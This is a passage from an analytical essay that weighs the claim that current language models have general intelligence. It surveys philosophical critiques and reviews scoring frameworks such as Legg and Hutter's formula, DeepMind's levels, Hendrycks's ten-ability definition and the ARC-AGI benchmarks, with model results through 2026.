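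The authors answer the objection that LLMs don't set their own goals by comparing them to the Oracle of Delphi, who spoke only when asked a question. Another commenter, Will Conner, thought this dismissed the objection too quickly, because adapting one's goals to a new situation is arguably part of general intelligence. The authors could reply that a model that can work out which goal a new situation calls for has the cognitive part of that ability and lacks only the disposition to act unprompted.

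Their answer about learning is weaker. LLMs need far more data than a child does, and the authors reply that someone who took ten years to master chess is just as good as someone who took one. That is true of chess, but we would expect the faster learner to do better at an unfamiliar game, and coping with unfamiliar tasks is much of what people mean by general intelligence.

### Whether the meaning of AGI has shifted

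In a reply that also appeared in *Nature* in a shorter form, Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, accuse Chen and colleagues of redefining the term. AGI, they say, originally meant robust and flexible competence in a wide range of environments, including new ones, and recent definitions have watered this down to good scores on benchmarks. They cite a definition of intelligence that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter gave in 2007. In symbols, it is

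$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent and $\mu$ is an environment. $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simpler environments count for more. Nobody can calculate the sum exactly, because it covers infinitely many environments and no general method exists for finding $K$.

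This definition supports one of the critics' two complaints, since a set of benchmarks samples very few environments and developers can prepare for them in advance. It does not support the other, that performance is the wrong kind of evidence, because the formula measures only an agent's results, not how it works inside. Gubrud's 1997 definition also referred to the work a system could do, so Chen and colleagues can fairly say that performance was part of the idea from the beginning.

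Marcus and his co-authors also cite economic evidence, such as Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) by at most 0.66% over ten years. They find such modest effects hard to reconcile with general intelligence. The authors they are criticising reply, according to Johnson, that general intelligence might lead to profitability but isn't defined by it. The economic sources also date from 2023 to 2025, so most of their evidence comes from weaker models than the ones in dispute.

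### What behaviour can and cannot show

Many of the critics object to inferring intelligence from behaviour at all. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces the *Nature* argument to functionalism, which he describes as the assumption that a machine is intelligent if it consistently behaves as if it were. Philosophers would usually call that behaviourism. Functionalists define a mental state by its role, which consists of what causes it, how it interacts with other states, and what actions it leads to. On their view, silicon could play that role as well as neurons, but something inside the system has to play it, so the system's inner organisation matters.

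The philosopher Tim Maudlin raised an old thought experiment at Daily Nous that shows how behaviourism and functionalism differ. In it, a table lists a sensible reply to every possible typed conversation. The table would pass any typed test, but few people would call it intelligent. A behaviourist has to accept it as intelligent, while a functionalist can reject it because looking up an entry involves nothing that plays the role of a belief or an inference.

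No such table could exist, because there are about $10^{143}$ possible 100-character messages using only letters and spaces, and only about $10^{80}$ atoms in the visible universe. An LLM that deals well with unfamiliar questions must therefore be doing something other than looking up answers. Maudlin considers the table's size irrelevant, because the example shows that a system could give good answers with no intelligence at all. He is right that such a system is conceivable, but Chen and colleagues need behaviour only as evidence of intelligence, and the strength of that evidence depends on which unintelligent systems could really exist.

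Maudlin's other point, which is harder to answer, is that when we infer intelligence from a stranger's sensible talk, we rely on knowing that the stranger has a human brain and grew up among people. He compares this to buying fruit. A glance is normally enough to tell that an apple is real, but it wouldn't be if we knew that many people had been working hard to make convincing imitations. Demanding more evidence from a machine is therefore good reasoning, not prejudice. Models' abilities are also uneven, so a few good answers are weaker evidence of other abilities than they would be from a person. Chen and colleagues note that we already demand more of LLMs than of people, and extra evidence can make up for missing background knowledge, but they haven't shown that the extra evidence so far is enough.

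Salvaggio puts the worry about imitation more strongly. Engineers build LLMs to produce the signs we use to recognise thought, so judging them by those signs is circular. This is a good objection to the Turing test, because a model trained on human text is likely to sound human whether or not it is intelligent. It is much less convincing for tasks where imitation isn't enough, such as writing a program that works. Salvaggio grants that a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that can. He thinks a difference remains when language is supposed to convey something, as in comforting a lonely person or describing police violence. Chen and colleagues could accept this, because having had an experience is different from being able to reason about it.

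The most radical critic is Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*. He says that defining intelligence through "cognitive tasks" is circular if "cognitive" just means requiring intelligence. He also thinks the definition is too broad, like defining gold as a yellow metal, which would let in pyrite. For Feser, intelligence consists in forming abstract concepts, combining them into propositions and reasoning logically from one proposition to another. He argues that computers only simulate this, because they respond to the physical form of symbols and never to their meaning. In his analogy, we know that a stage magician isn't doing magic, however good the tricks, because we know what kind of methods he uses, and we can judge computers the same way.

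Defenders of the claim can reply to the charge of circularity that people could identify gold from samples long before they knew its chemistry, and that we can recognize intelligence from clear cases in the same way. The pyrite example shows the risk in this, but chemists did find tests that distinguish pyrite from gold. It is unclear what test would distinguish real reasoning from a perfect simulation of it. The analogy with magic also has a gap. A magician only seems to saw a woman in half, but a machine that "simulates" finding a proof produces a proof that mathematicians can check and use. Neurons also respond to electrical and chemical signals and not to meanings. Feser can accept this because he believes that the human intellect is not material, but critics who think the brain does all our thinking can't use his argument so easily.

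Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, offers a version that doesn't depend on such a view of the mind. He argues that while we can't fully explain how people produce intelligent behaviour, we can fully explain what LLMs do by the statistical optimisation of next-token prediction. We therefore don't need to add intelligence to the explanation. But next-token prediction is the goal of training, and knowing that goal explains little about what the trained network does when it solves a particular problem. Leon Bergen told Johnson that researchers still lack a detailed account of how the abilities of LLMs emerged. Vannacci's reasoning also implies that if neuroscientists one day explained the brain completely, they would have shown that people were never intelligent.

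### How much breadth is sufficient

If behaviour can be good evidence, the argument depends on what "sufficient" means. To take invented figures, suppose there are 100 kinds of cognitive task and a model does 90 of them as well as an expert. If each job needs 20 of the 100 kinds, chosen at random, the model can do all the tasks at that level in only about one job in ten. It would count as general if the standard were the share of tasks it can do, but would fall far short if it had to be able to replace a colleague.

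Almost any threshold for general intelligence would separate a person from a pocket calculator, but LLMs lie somewhere between the two, so these clear cases don't settle whether LLMs qualify. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) doubt that a correct threshold exists. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and consider it more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. Since nobody has a uniquely right way to list and weight these, one formula might rank a system above people and an equally plausible one might rank it below them. Published numerical scores for AGI depend on such a choice of weights.

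This supports the first half of the *Nature* argument but weakens the second. Today's LLMs clearly have general intelligence in the sense that contrasts with narrow systems like chess programs. Whether they have it at "human level" has no single answer if there is no single scale. The philosophical blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) reaches much the same view, arguing that human-level intelligence is a tangle of related abilities, so the answer is yes in one sense and no in another. *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* (Rodriguez Louro and Rodger, 2026) questions the standard itself, because human intelligence is social and collective. Defenders of the *Nature* essay can reply that it compares LLMs only with individuals, which makes its claim easier to defend but more modest.

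### Failures that people would not make

LLMs sometimes fail at things that almost any adult can do, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject the common view that these failures prove there is no real intelligence behind the successes. Image classifiers can mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle after changes to the picture that no person would notice. Similarly, people see lines of equal length as unequal in optical illusions, yet nobody concludes that people lack general intelligence. A system with a very different architecture will have different blind spots. A single bizarre failure therefore shows a gap in a system's abilities but little about their breadth. For the same reason, enthusiasts can't infer broad ability from a high score on an IQ test.

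The defence works if the failures are isolated. Failures throughout ordinary work reduce the range of goals the system can achieve, whether or not a person would make the same mistakes. Recognising one's own weaknesses matters too. Chen and colleagues answer the complaint that LLMs hallucinate, or present false statements as fact, by noting that people also state false memories confidently. A commenter at Daily Nous replied that a philosophy professor can usually tell you which questions are outside her expertise. Marcus and his co-authors describe an experiment in which LLMs and people rated the reliability of news sources. The ratings often matched, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models tended to give confident verdicts. Marcus and his co-authors present this as a difference in hidden processes, but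 researchers found it by observing behaviour, which suggests that better tests could detect the weakness and show when a later model has overcome it.

A correct answer that a model shouldn't have been able to give can weaken the evidence for its breadth more than an odd mistake, because it casts doubt on the model's other correct answers. Marcus and his co-authors cite medical studies in which models stayed accurate even when key information was missing from the question, and then became unstable after minor changes to the inputs. If a model gives the right diagnosis without the scan, its earlier right answers are poor evidence that it can read scans.

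## Two attempts to score general intelligence

The *Nature* essay sets no exact threshold for general intelligence. Other researchers have tried to put a level or a percentage on it, so they have to decide which tasks count and how much. Legg and Hutter's 2007 formula, which the essay's critics cite, does this by adding up an agent's rewards across infinitely many environments and giving the simpler ones more weight. The formula expresses an idea they distilled from some 70 earlier definitions, that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" (quoted in Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, *On the Measure of a Model*, 2025).

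An environment's weight is $2^{-K}$, where $K$ is the length in bits of its shortest description, so each extra bit halves the weight. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of about one thousandth, and one with a 30-bit description about a billionth. Any single complicated environment, such as an office job, therefore contributes almost nothing to the score.

Nobody can compute $K$ in general because finding the shortest program would mean running every shorter candidate to see what it produces. Some candidates run forever, and no general method can identify all of those in advance. $K$ also depends on the programming language. In a language with a built-in command for chess, chess is a very simple environment. Using the formula therefore still requires choosing what counts. Fletcher and Khan (2026) add in *Pathways to AGI* that the formula ignores limited resources. An agent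 that needed a million years of computation for each move could still get a top score.

### DeepMind's levels

"Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote, replaced the infinite sum with a grid. Its rows are levels of performance, and its two columns separate narrow systems, built for a clearly limited set of tasks, from general ones, which handle a wide range of non-physical tasks and can learn new skills. The examples below are placed as they were in the 2023 paper.

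| Level | Performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
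| 5. Superhuman | Better than every person | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet |

From level 2 upwards, a model is compared only with people who have the relevant skill, so its English prose is judged against that of fluent, literate adults. Morris and colleagues judged that the chatbots of 2023 had reached the competent level at short essays and simple programming, but only the emerging level at most other tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right. A general system is rated at the level it reaches on most tasks, so they called these chatbots "Emerging AGI".

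Part of the disagreement over AGI is about which row of the grid to call AGI. Morris and colleagues place Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition, which the models of 2023 met, at level 1. They match OpenAI's "most economically valuable work" to level 4, and think level 2 best fits most older ideas of AGI.

But the paper contains no test, and it leaves open which tasks count and how many a system must master. It suggests that the required share would be very high but probably below 100%, since people are generally intelligent without being good at everything. It also says that finding tasks that people can typically do and a system can't is enough to show that the system is not an AGI at some level. These two rules can conflict, since a model that matched the median skilled adult on 95 tasks out of 100 might pass by the first and fail by the second. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026),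 Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) criticised the grid's columns for treating generality as all or nothing, and proposed five degrees of generality based on how broad a range of tasks a system has mastered.

DeepMind's next framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, replaced the single level with separate results for ten mental faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition. Testers would give the same unpublished tasks to a system and to a large, representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, then report the percentage of people the system beats on each faculty. These adults are easier to beat than the skilled adults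 used for comparison in the 2023 framework. Few adults can program, for example, so a system could beat the median adult at programming while being worse than most programmers.

Under this scheme, a system that falls below the human median on even one faculty has a significant weakness, however well it does on the other nine. This standard is strict, because half of all people fall below the median on any given faculty. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would be above the median on all of them. If every pair correlated at 0.5 and scores followed a bell curve, one in eleven would be. A system could therefore fail this standard and be no more uneven than most people. The paper plots only hypothetical systems, and according to the paper, good tests are still missing for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition.

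### Minimal AGI and Legg's forecast

Legg, now DeepMind's chief AGI scientist, also uses a simpler scale. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, minimal AGI is an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. Full AGI covers the whole range of human thought, including developing a new scientific theory or composing a symphony. Legg expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI.

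In September 2026 Legg kept his estimate of 50% by 2028 and said it was too early to declare that AGI had arrived, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese account of a Financial Times interview. In November he raised the estimate to 65%, according to Inc. Russia. Its article refers only to AGI, but presumably means the same event. It links the change to a run of AI-assisted results in mathematics and physics that month, but doesn't quote Legg making that link.

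Going from 50% to 65% raises the odds from 1 to about 1.9. By Bayes' rule, Legg therefore treated what he learned in those two months as nearly twice as likely if minimal AGI is coming by 2028 as if it isn't, which is a moderate update. The reports don't specify whether he means by the end of 2027 or by the end of 2028, which is about twice as far from November 2026. Legg works for a company that is trying to build AGI, so he may be inclined to expect it, though he also rejected rivals' claims that it already exists. His forecast is an informed opinion about the trend and does not support the present-system claim.

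### Ten abilities and a percentage

*A Definition of AGI*, which Dan Hendrycks and 32 co-authors published in October 2025, does score real systems. The co-authors include Marcus, the critic of LLMs, and Kevin McGrew, a specialist in human intelligence testing. The paper defines AGI as a system that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. It takes its list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence.

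That theory came from giving many people many different tests and seeing which scores rise and fall together. People who are good at spotting the rule behind one series of shapes, for example, tend to be good at similar puzzles. The theory groups correlated narrow abilities into broad ones, such as reasoning or visual processing, and places general intelligence above them all. Hendrycks and his co-authors chose ten broad abilities, gave each a weight of 10%, and divided that weight among smaller tasks.

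| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

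GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4. A third of that gain came from handling images and sound, which GPT-4 couldn't do at all in this assessment, and most of the rest came from reasoning and mathematics. GPT-5 is a 2025 model, and later models may score considerably higher than its 57%.

The zero for long-term memory storage means that neither model could learn something in one session and reliably recall it in another. The sample questions are about the plot of a film shown last weekend, yesterday's conversation or a grocery list. Developers work around this weakness by putting months of documents into the model's input, or by letting the model search them. *A Definition of AGI* calls such workarounds "capability contortions", because they use a strength to cover for a missing ability, and argues that they are expensive and fail on tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience.

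*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* takes nearly the opposite view of tools. It recommends testing the whole product, including any built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose how the parts work and users never interact with the model alone. An assistant whose surrounding software keeps good notes might therefore get credit for memory under DeepMind's scheme but very little under Hendrycks's. DeepMind's rule is better for predicting what a product can do, provided the tests run long enough to expose poor note-keeping, while Hendrycks's is better for identifying what the model itself lacks.

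The scoring is also rather informal. *A Definition of AGI* specifies tasks instead of supplying a fixed test, so anyone can grade a model by hand, and two graders may disagree. A score of 100% means mastery of every ability on the list, which the paper distinguishes from merely having a college degree, so many well-educated adults would score lower. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* says that earlier benchmarks, including this one, lack robust comparisons with human performance. Without such a comparison, it's hard to say how far a score of 57% is below an actual adult's.

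### How the averaging decides the verdict

The total of 57% is an arithmetic mean, since each of the ten abilities has the same weight. The scores could also be combined using the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of their product, or the minimum, which is the lowest score. The table shows all three for GPT-5's profile and for three invented ones.

| Profile | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
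|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 as published | 57% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 with 1 point out of 10 for memory storage | 58% | 49% | 10% |
| Perfect on nine abilities, 1 point out of 10 for memory storage | 91% | 79% | 10% |
| 57% on every ability | 57% | 57% | 57% |

If the threshold for AGI were 75%, the third system would pass by either mean but fall far short by the minimum. GPT-5 and the system in the last row, which scores the same in every area, have the same arithmetic mean but differ on the other two measures.

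The methods differ in whether a strength in one ability can make up for a weakness in another. The arithmetic mean assumes that it can, point for point, which is reasonable if a system can choose tasks that suit it. The minimum allows no such compensation, which better fits a job that needs every ability at some stage. The geometric mean is a compromise, but it is extremely sensitive to scores near zero. Giving GPT-5 a tenth of a point for memory storage would raise its geometric mean from 0% to 39%, and no hand-graded test is precise enough to justify such a jump.

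*A Definition of AGI* compares a mind to an engine that is limited by its weakest component. That analogy supports using something like the lowest ability score, but the paper's best-known number is a sum of the scores. The authors acknowledge that a system with a total of 90% and no memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile. They also say that equal weights are only one reasonable choice. GPT-5 would score 63% if memory storage were left out and the other nine abilities were weighted equally, but 44% if memory storage made up 30% of the total.

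### Whether a human structure fits machines

The ten abilities describe how scores cluster among people, and machines' scores may cluster differently. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that scores on very different mental tests are positively correlated, and proposed that a single general factor, $g$, explains the correlations. Researchers usually measure $g$ as the first principal component, the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation between test-takers. In people, this component typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance (Krakauer 2026, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*).

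Krakauer did the same analysis with AI models as the test-takers, using published scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks. Only 42% of the possible scores were available. Across eight benchmarks with enough data, all 28 pairwise correlations were positive, with a mean of 0.82. For the 19 models with scores on the same five benchmarks, the first component accounted for 90% of the variance. Ilić and Gignac had earlier found about 66% in a study of 591 models. By this measure, models have a stronger general factor than people do.

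That doesn't show that any model is generally intelligent. A general factor describes differences within a group, so a group of models that are all weak could still have a very strong general factor. It also doesn't show that a single ability inside the models produces the scores. Among children aged 4 to 14, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both grow with age. Models' scores could likewise correlate because, as Krakauer notes, later models are better at almost everything, models train on overlapping text, and developers work to improve the same benchmarks. Ilić and Gignac concluded that the correlations in their data reflect achievement more than intelligence, because they found little sign of an ability to deal with new problems.

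Krakauer also found that the general factor weakened once reasoning models appeared. On four benchmarks, the first component fell from 92% of the variance in 2023 and early 2024 to 64% after September 2024, which would fit a split between models that reason at length and models that recall widely. But the later figure is based on only four models, so the first component would have to account for at least a third of the variance even if the benchmarks were unrelated. Krakauer acknowledges that there is too little data to confirm a second factor. The evidence for a strong general factor is reasonably good, but the evidence that it weakened is only suggestive.

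GPT-5's scores give a more direct reason to doubt that the human categories fit machines. Within working memory, it got full marks for text, a quarter for images and none for sound. In the speed tests, it scored points for reading, writing and arithmetic but none for reaction time, visual comparison or moving a pointer. Its scores seem to depend on the medium at least as clearly as on the human ability being tested. Hendrycks and his co-authors can reply that their list only needs to cover what an educated adult can do, however a machine's abilities are structured. That is a fair defence of the list, but it doesn't justify judging a machine's whole ability by a few tests.

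### Which tasks count

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that the word "general" has no meaning until we specify the tasks. He defines a system's generality as its expected performance,

$$\mathcal{G}_{\mu}(A;B) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\mu}\big[\Pi(\tau,A;B)\big]$$

Here $A$ is the system, $B$ is its budget of computation, time and other resources, and $\Pi$ is its performance on a task $\tau$. The tasks are drawn from a distribution $\mu$, a symbol that stood for an environment in Legg and Hutter's formula. Suppose, for illustration, that a model succeeds at 95% of self-contained tasks and 20% of tasks that require remembering the previous week. If one task in ten requires such memory, the model's generality is 87.5%. If half of them do, it is 57.5%. Legg and Hutter's weights are one such distribution, and Hendrycks's ten equally weighted domains are another.

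This part of the argument is hard to disagree with, since a task list of "anything at all" would include problems that no computer can solve. Majumdar also claims that arbitrarily small changes in the distribution can destroy AGI, but a tiny change can reverse the verdict only for a system already very close to the threshold. If performance runs from 0 to 1, moving 1% of the weight to different tasks changes the average by at most one percentage point. The fragility of the yes-or-no label is a good reason to prefer profiles to labels.

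Majumdar also argues that no computable procedure can correctly certify AGI in every case. Similar results apply to almost any interesting property of what ordinary programs do, but engineers still learn a lot by testing those programs. His result rules out a perfect test for AGI, but neither DeepMind nor Hendrycks claims to have one.

Dhar and colleagues propose that researchers stop trying to measure intelligence. They separate three assumptions behind intelligence tests: that a system should do well on a wide range of tasks, that some fixed set of tasks represents this range, and that a real inner property called intelligence explains the results. They keep only the first. As evidence, they show that models that do better on the ARC puzzles, a test meant to capture intelligence, are not necessarily the ones people prefer when they compare answers in LMArena. But users may just be rewarding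 a pleasant style. Dropping the word "intelligence" also doesn't remove the difficulty Majumdar raised, because their measure still needs a representative sample of tasks and someone has to decide what the sample should represent.

Their more useful proposal is to plot a model's success rate against the difficulty of the task. Two models can have the same average although one fails only the hardest tasks and the other fails some trivial ones, and the curve would show the difference. They then define generality as $1/S$, where $S$ is the spread of the curve:

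$$S^2 = \int_0^\infty (h-\bar{h})^2\,\psi(h)\,dh$$

Here $h$ is difficulty, $\psi(h)$ is the success rate at that difficulty, and $\bar{h}$ is the average difficulty weighted by success. A model that solves everything up to some difficulty and nothing beyond it has a small spread for its level of ability, which is the predictable behaviour the measure is meant to reward. But the spread also grows with ability. A model that solves every task up to difficulty 2 has a generality of about 1.2, while one that solves every task up to difficulty 8 has only about 0.15, even though it can do everything the weaker model can. Generality is therefore informative only alongside a measure of how difficult the tasks a model can solve are.

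## The ARC puzzles as a test of learning something new

Most of the scores so far measure what a system can do, regardless of how much preparation it needed. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argued that the preparation matters more than the score. A person who plays chess well must have learned it, and can probably learn many other things. A chess program's skill doesn't show the same ability to learn, because its developers may have written their own knowledge into it or trained it on millions of games. Chollet wrote that with unlimited knowledge or data, developers can "buy" any level of skill without making the system better at coping with something new.

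He therefore defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. The full definition averages over a range of tasks and includes several weights, but its core is roughly a ratio:

$$\text{efficiency} \approx \frac{\text{skill reached} \times \text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

Priors are the relevant knowledge a system starts with, and experience is the practice it has had at the task. Generalisation difficulty is how far the test departs from what the priors and practice cover. Suppose two programs with the same priors learn to play a new card game equally well, one after 20 hands and the other after 20,000. They would get the same score on an ordinary benchmark, but the first is far more intelligent by Chollet's definition.

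Chollet's formula, like Legg and Hutter's, relies on the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can calculate it exactly. As a practical test, he also published a set of puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC, now ARC-AGI-1). The puzzles require very little prior knowledge and are supposed to be impossible to practise for. If so, the score reflects how well the solver learns.

### The first puzzles and how they fell

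*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) includes an example puzzle in which each input is a 3 × 3 grid with one grey cell in every row. In the output, the whole row is red if the grey cell was on the left, yellow if in the middle, and green if on the right. The solver sees a few pairs of input and output grids with no explanation, and then has to produce the output for a new input. If the new grid's grey cells are on the right, left and middle, from top to bottom, the answer is a green row, a red row and a yellow row.

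Other puzzles have grids of up to 30 × 30 cells, and each follows a different rule. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) write in *ARC Prize 2025* that solvers need only "core knowledge", such as the idea of an object and simple arithmetic, most of which children have before the age of four. Official scores come from puzzles that the organisers keep private. Two people who tried the original private set scored 97% and 98%.

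Computers did badly on the puzzles for years. The winner of a public contest in 2020 solved about 20% of them by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. By 2024 the best contest entry had reached 53.5% with test-time training, which adjusts a network's parameters to the examples in each puzzle before it answers. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that LLMs without reasoning training still did poorly in March 2026. Chollet and Mike Knoop co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, usually called ARC Prize, which now runs the tests.

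In December 2024 an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. ARC Prize first estimated the cost of the larger run at about $3,000 per puzzle, and later thought it might be nearer $30,000. The results were the first strong sign that reasoning models could work out unfamiliar rules, but the method was expensive for puzzles that people solve in about 30 seconds on average. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of ARC systems, found that systems with similar accuracy differed in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor measure of intelligence in Chollet's sense. By July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 97.5%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

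Beger and colleagues doubt that a correct grid shows that a model has grasped a puzzle's rule. They tested five models on five other uses of each rule: writing a program that applies it, judging whether five pairs of grids follow it, inventing a new pair, repairing a faulty pair, and working backwards from an output to a possible input. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 produced the correct grid for 84–89% of the public puzzles. But the best of the five models passed all five tests on only 58% of the puzzles, and the worst on 21%. On 50 new puzzles the team made by hand, the models passed all five tests on only 1–8%.

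Much of the drop on the public puzzles could come from requiring a model to pass all five tests. A model that passes each of five independent tests 90% of the time passes all five only 59% of the time. The results on the new puzzles are harder to explain this way, since even 8% corresponds to a success rate of only about 60% on each test. But nobody has measured how often ordinary people would pass all five, and most of the models ran at low reasoning effort. More telling, models often contradicted a rule they had written correctly as a program. A person who had understood the rule would be unlikely to do that often.

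### Version 2 and practice on similar puzzles

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grids but made the rules more complicated, for example by requiring several steps in sequence or by giving shapes a symbolic meaning. People took about five minutes per puzzle on average. No more than ten members of the public tried each puzzle, and at least two of them solved it.

The released version of o3 scored about 3%. The best contest entry of 2025 reached 24%, at 20 cents per puzzle. Late that year, Chollet and colleagues measured Gemini 3 Pro at 31% for $0.81 per puzzle, and at 54% for $31 per puzzle when a company called Poetiq added software that repeatedly checked and revised its answers. The Decoder reported that Opus 5 scored 90.4% in July 2026. Within about 16 months, a test designed to be hard for reasoning models was nearly saturated.

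Chollet and colleagues suspect that what they call knowledge-dependent overfitting contributed to the rise. In ordinary overfitting, a model memorises particular examples and fails on new ones. Reasoning models can adapt to puzzles somewhat different from those they have seen, so a developer can raise the score without seeing the private puzzles. The developer asks a model to invent ARC-like puzzles and solve them, checks the solutions automatically, trains the model on the reasoning that worked, and repeats this millions of times. The model has then practised on puzzles similar to most of the private ones, even though it has never seen those exact puzzles.

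Their evidence comes from a test of Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC represents colours as numbers, and the test prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours, yet the model's reasoning correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. Gemini had evidently learned the ARC format during training. But the colour code is public, so this doesn't show that Google trained Gemini on millions of similar puzzles. Chollet and colleagues admit that they can't tell how much such training raised the scores or whether any developer did it deliberately.

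### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with games. The player sees a 64 × 64 grid in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move, or select a cell. There are no instructions, so the player has to find out what the keys do and what counts as winning. Nothing moves between turns, so reflexes don't help. In one game, code-named cd82, one key rotates a container and another pours paint. The player must work out that the goal is to reproduce a picture shown in the corner. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

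The designers tried to make practice less useful. They avoided letters, numbers, familiar symbols and similarities to existing games. To check that two games were different, they asked whether one program could solve both and still be less than half as long as two separate programs combined. They published 25 games and kept 110 private. The private games are harder and mostly use different mechanics. ARC Prize uses half of them, called "semi-private", to test commercial models through the developers' servers, which carries a small risk of leaks.

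Ten members of the public tried each game, and a game qualified only if at least two of them completed every level at the first attempt. When ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that every game met this standard, not that a typical person can solve them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published records of play that the average human tester would score 48%.

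The scoring rule compares the number of actions a model takes with the number people take. An action is a move that affects the game, so thinking costs nothing. The score for one level in the April 2026 version of the paper is

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

Here $a$ is the number of actions the model took, and $h$ is roughly the median number among the people who completed that level. If the median is 30 actions, a model that needs 40 gets $(30/40)^2 \approx 56\%$, and one that needs 60 gets 25%. Squaring penalises trial and error heavily. For a model that needs only 20, the formula as printed caps the ratio at 1.15 and then squares it, which gives 132%. According to the paper's text, a level is worth at most 115%, so the authors may have meant to square the ratio before applying the cap.

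In a five-level game, the levels have weights of 1 to 5. If a model matches people on level 1, scores 56% on level 2 and 25% on level 3, and then gets stuck, its score for the game is $(1 \times 1 + 2 \times 0.56 + 3 \times 0.25)/15$, or 19%. A further cap prevents a model from making up for unfinished levels by being very efficient on the others. The benchmark score is the average over all games, so a score of 50% doesn't mean the model finished half of them.

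The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes a stricter scoring rule at launch, which compared the model with the second-best of the ten players and gave no bonus for beating that person. This probably explains why Claude Opus 4.6 had 0.25% in the first reports but 0.50%, the best launch score, in the April paper. A model would average 0.50% over the 55 semi-private games if it finished only the easy first level of about four games at human efficiency.

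### From under 1% to nearly 100%

ARC Prize studied 160 attempts by the next two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which also scored below 1%. According to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, Opus 4.7 had learned by its sixth move in cd82 that one key rotated the container and another poured paint, but it never combined these facts into a plan. GPT-5.5 mistook another game for the arcade game Breakout and wasted its moves on a nonexistent paddle and ball. In these cases, the models' knowledge of other games made them worse at learning the new one.

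GPT-5.6 Sol then scored 7.8%, and Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July. On 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results on the semi-private games for two different harnesses:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
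| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The baseline includes only people who finished the level, so it is a fairly demanding comparison. Astra's result contradicts ARC Prize's expectation that models would still need far more exploration than people even once models could finish the games.

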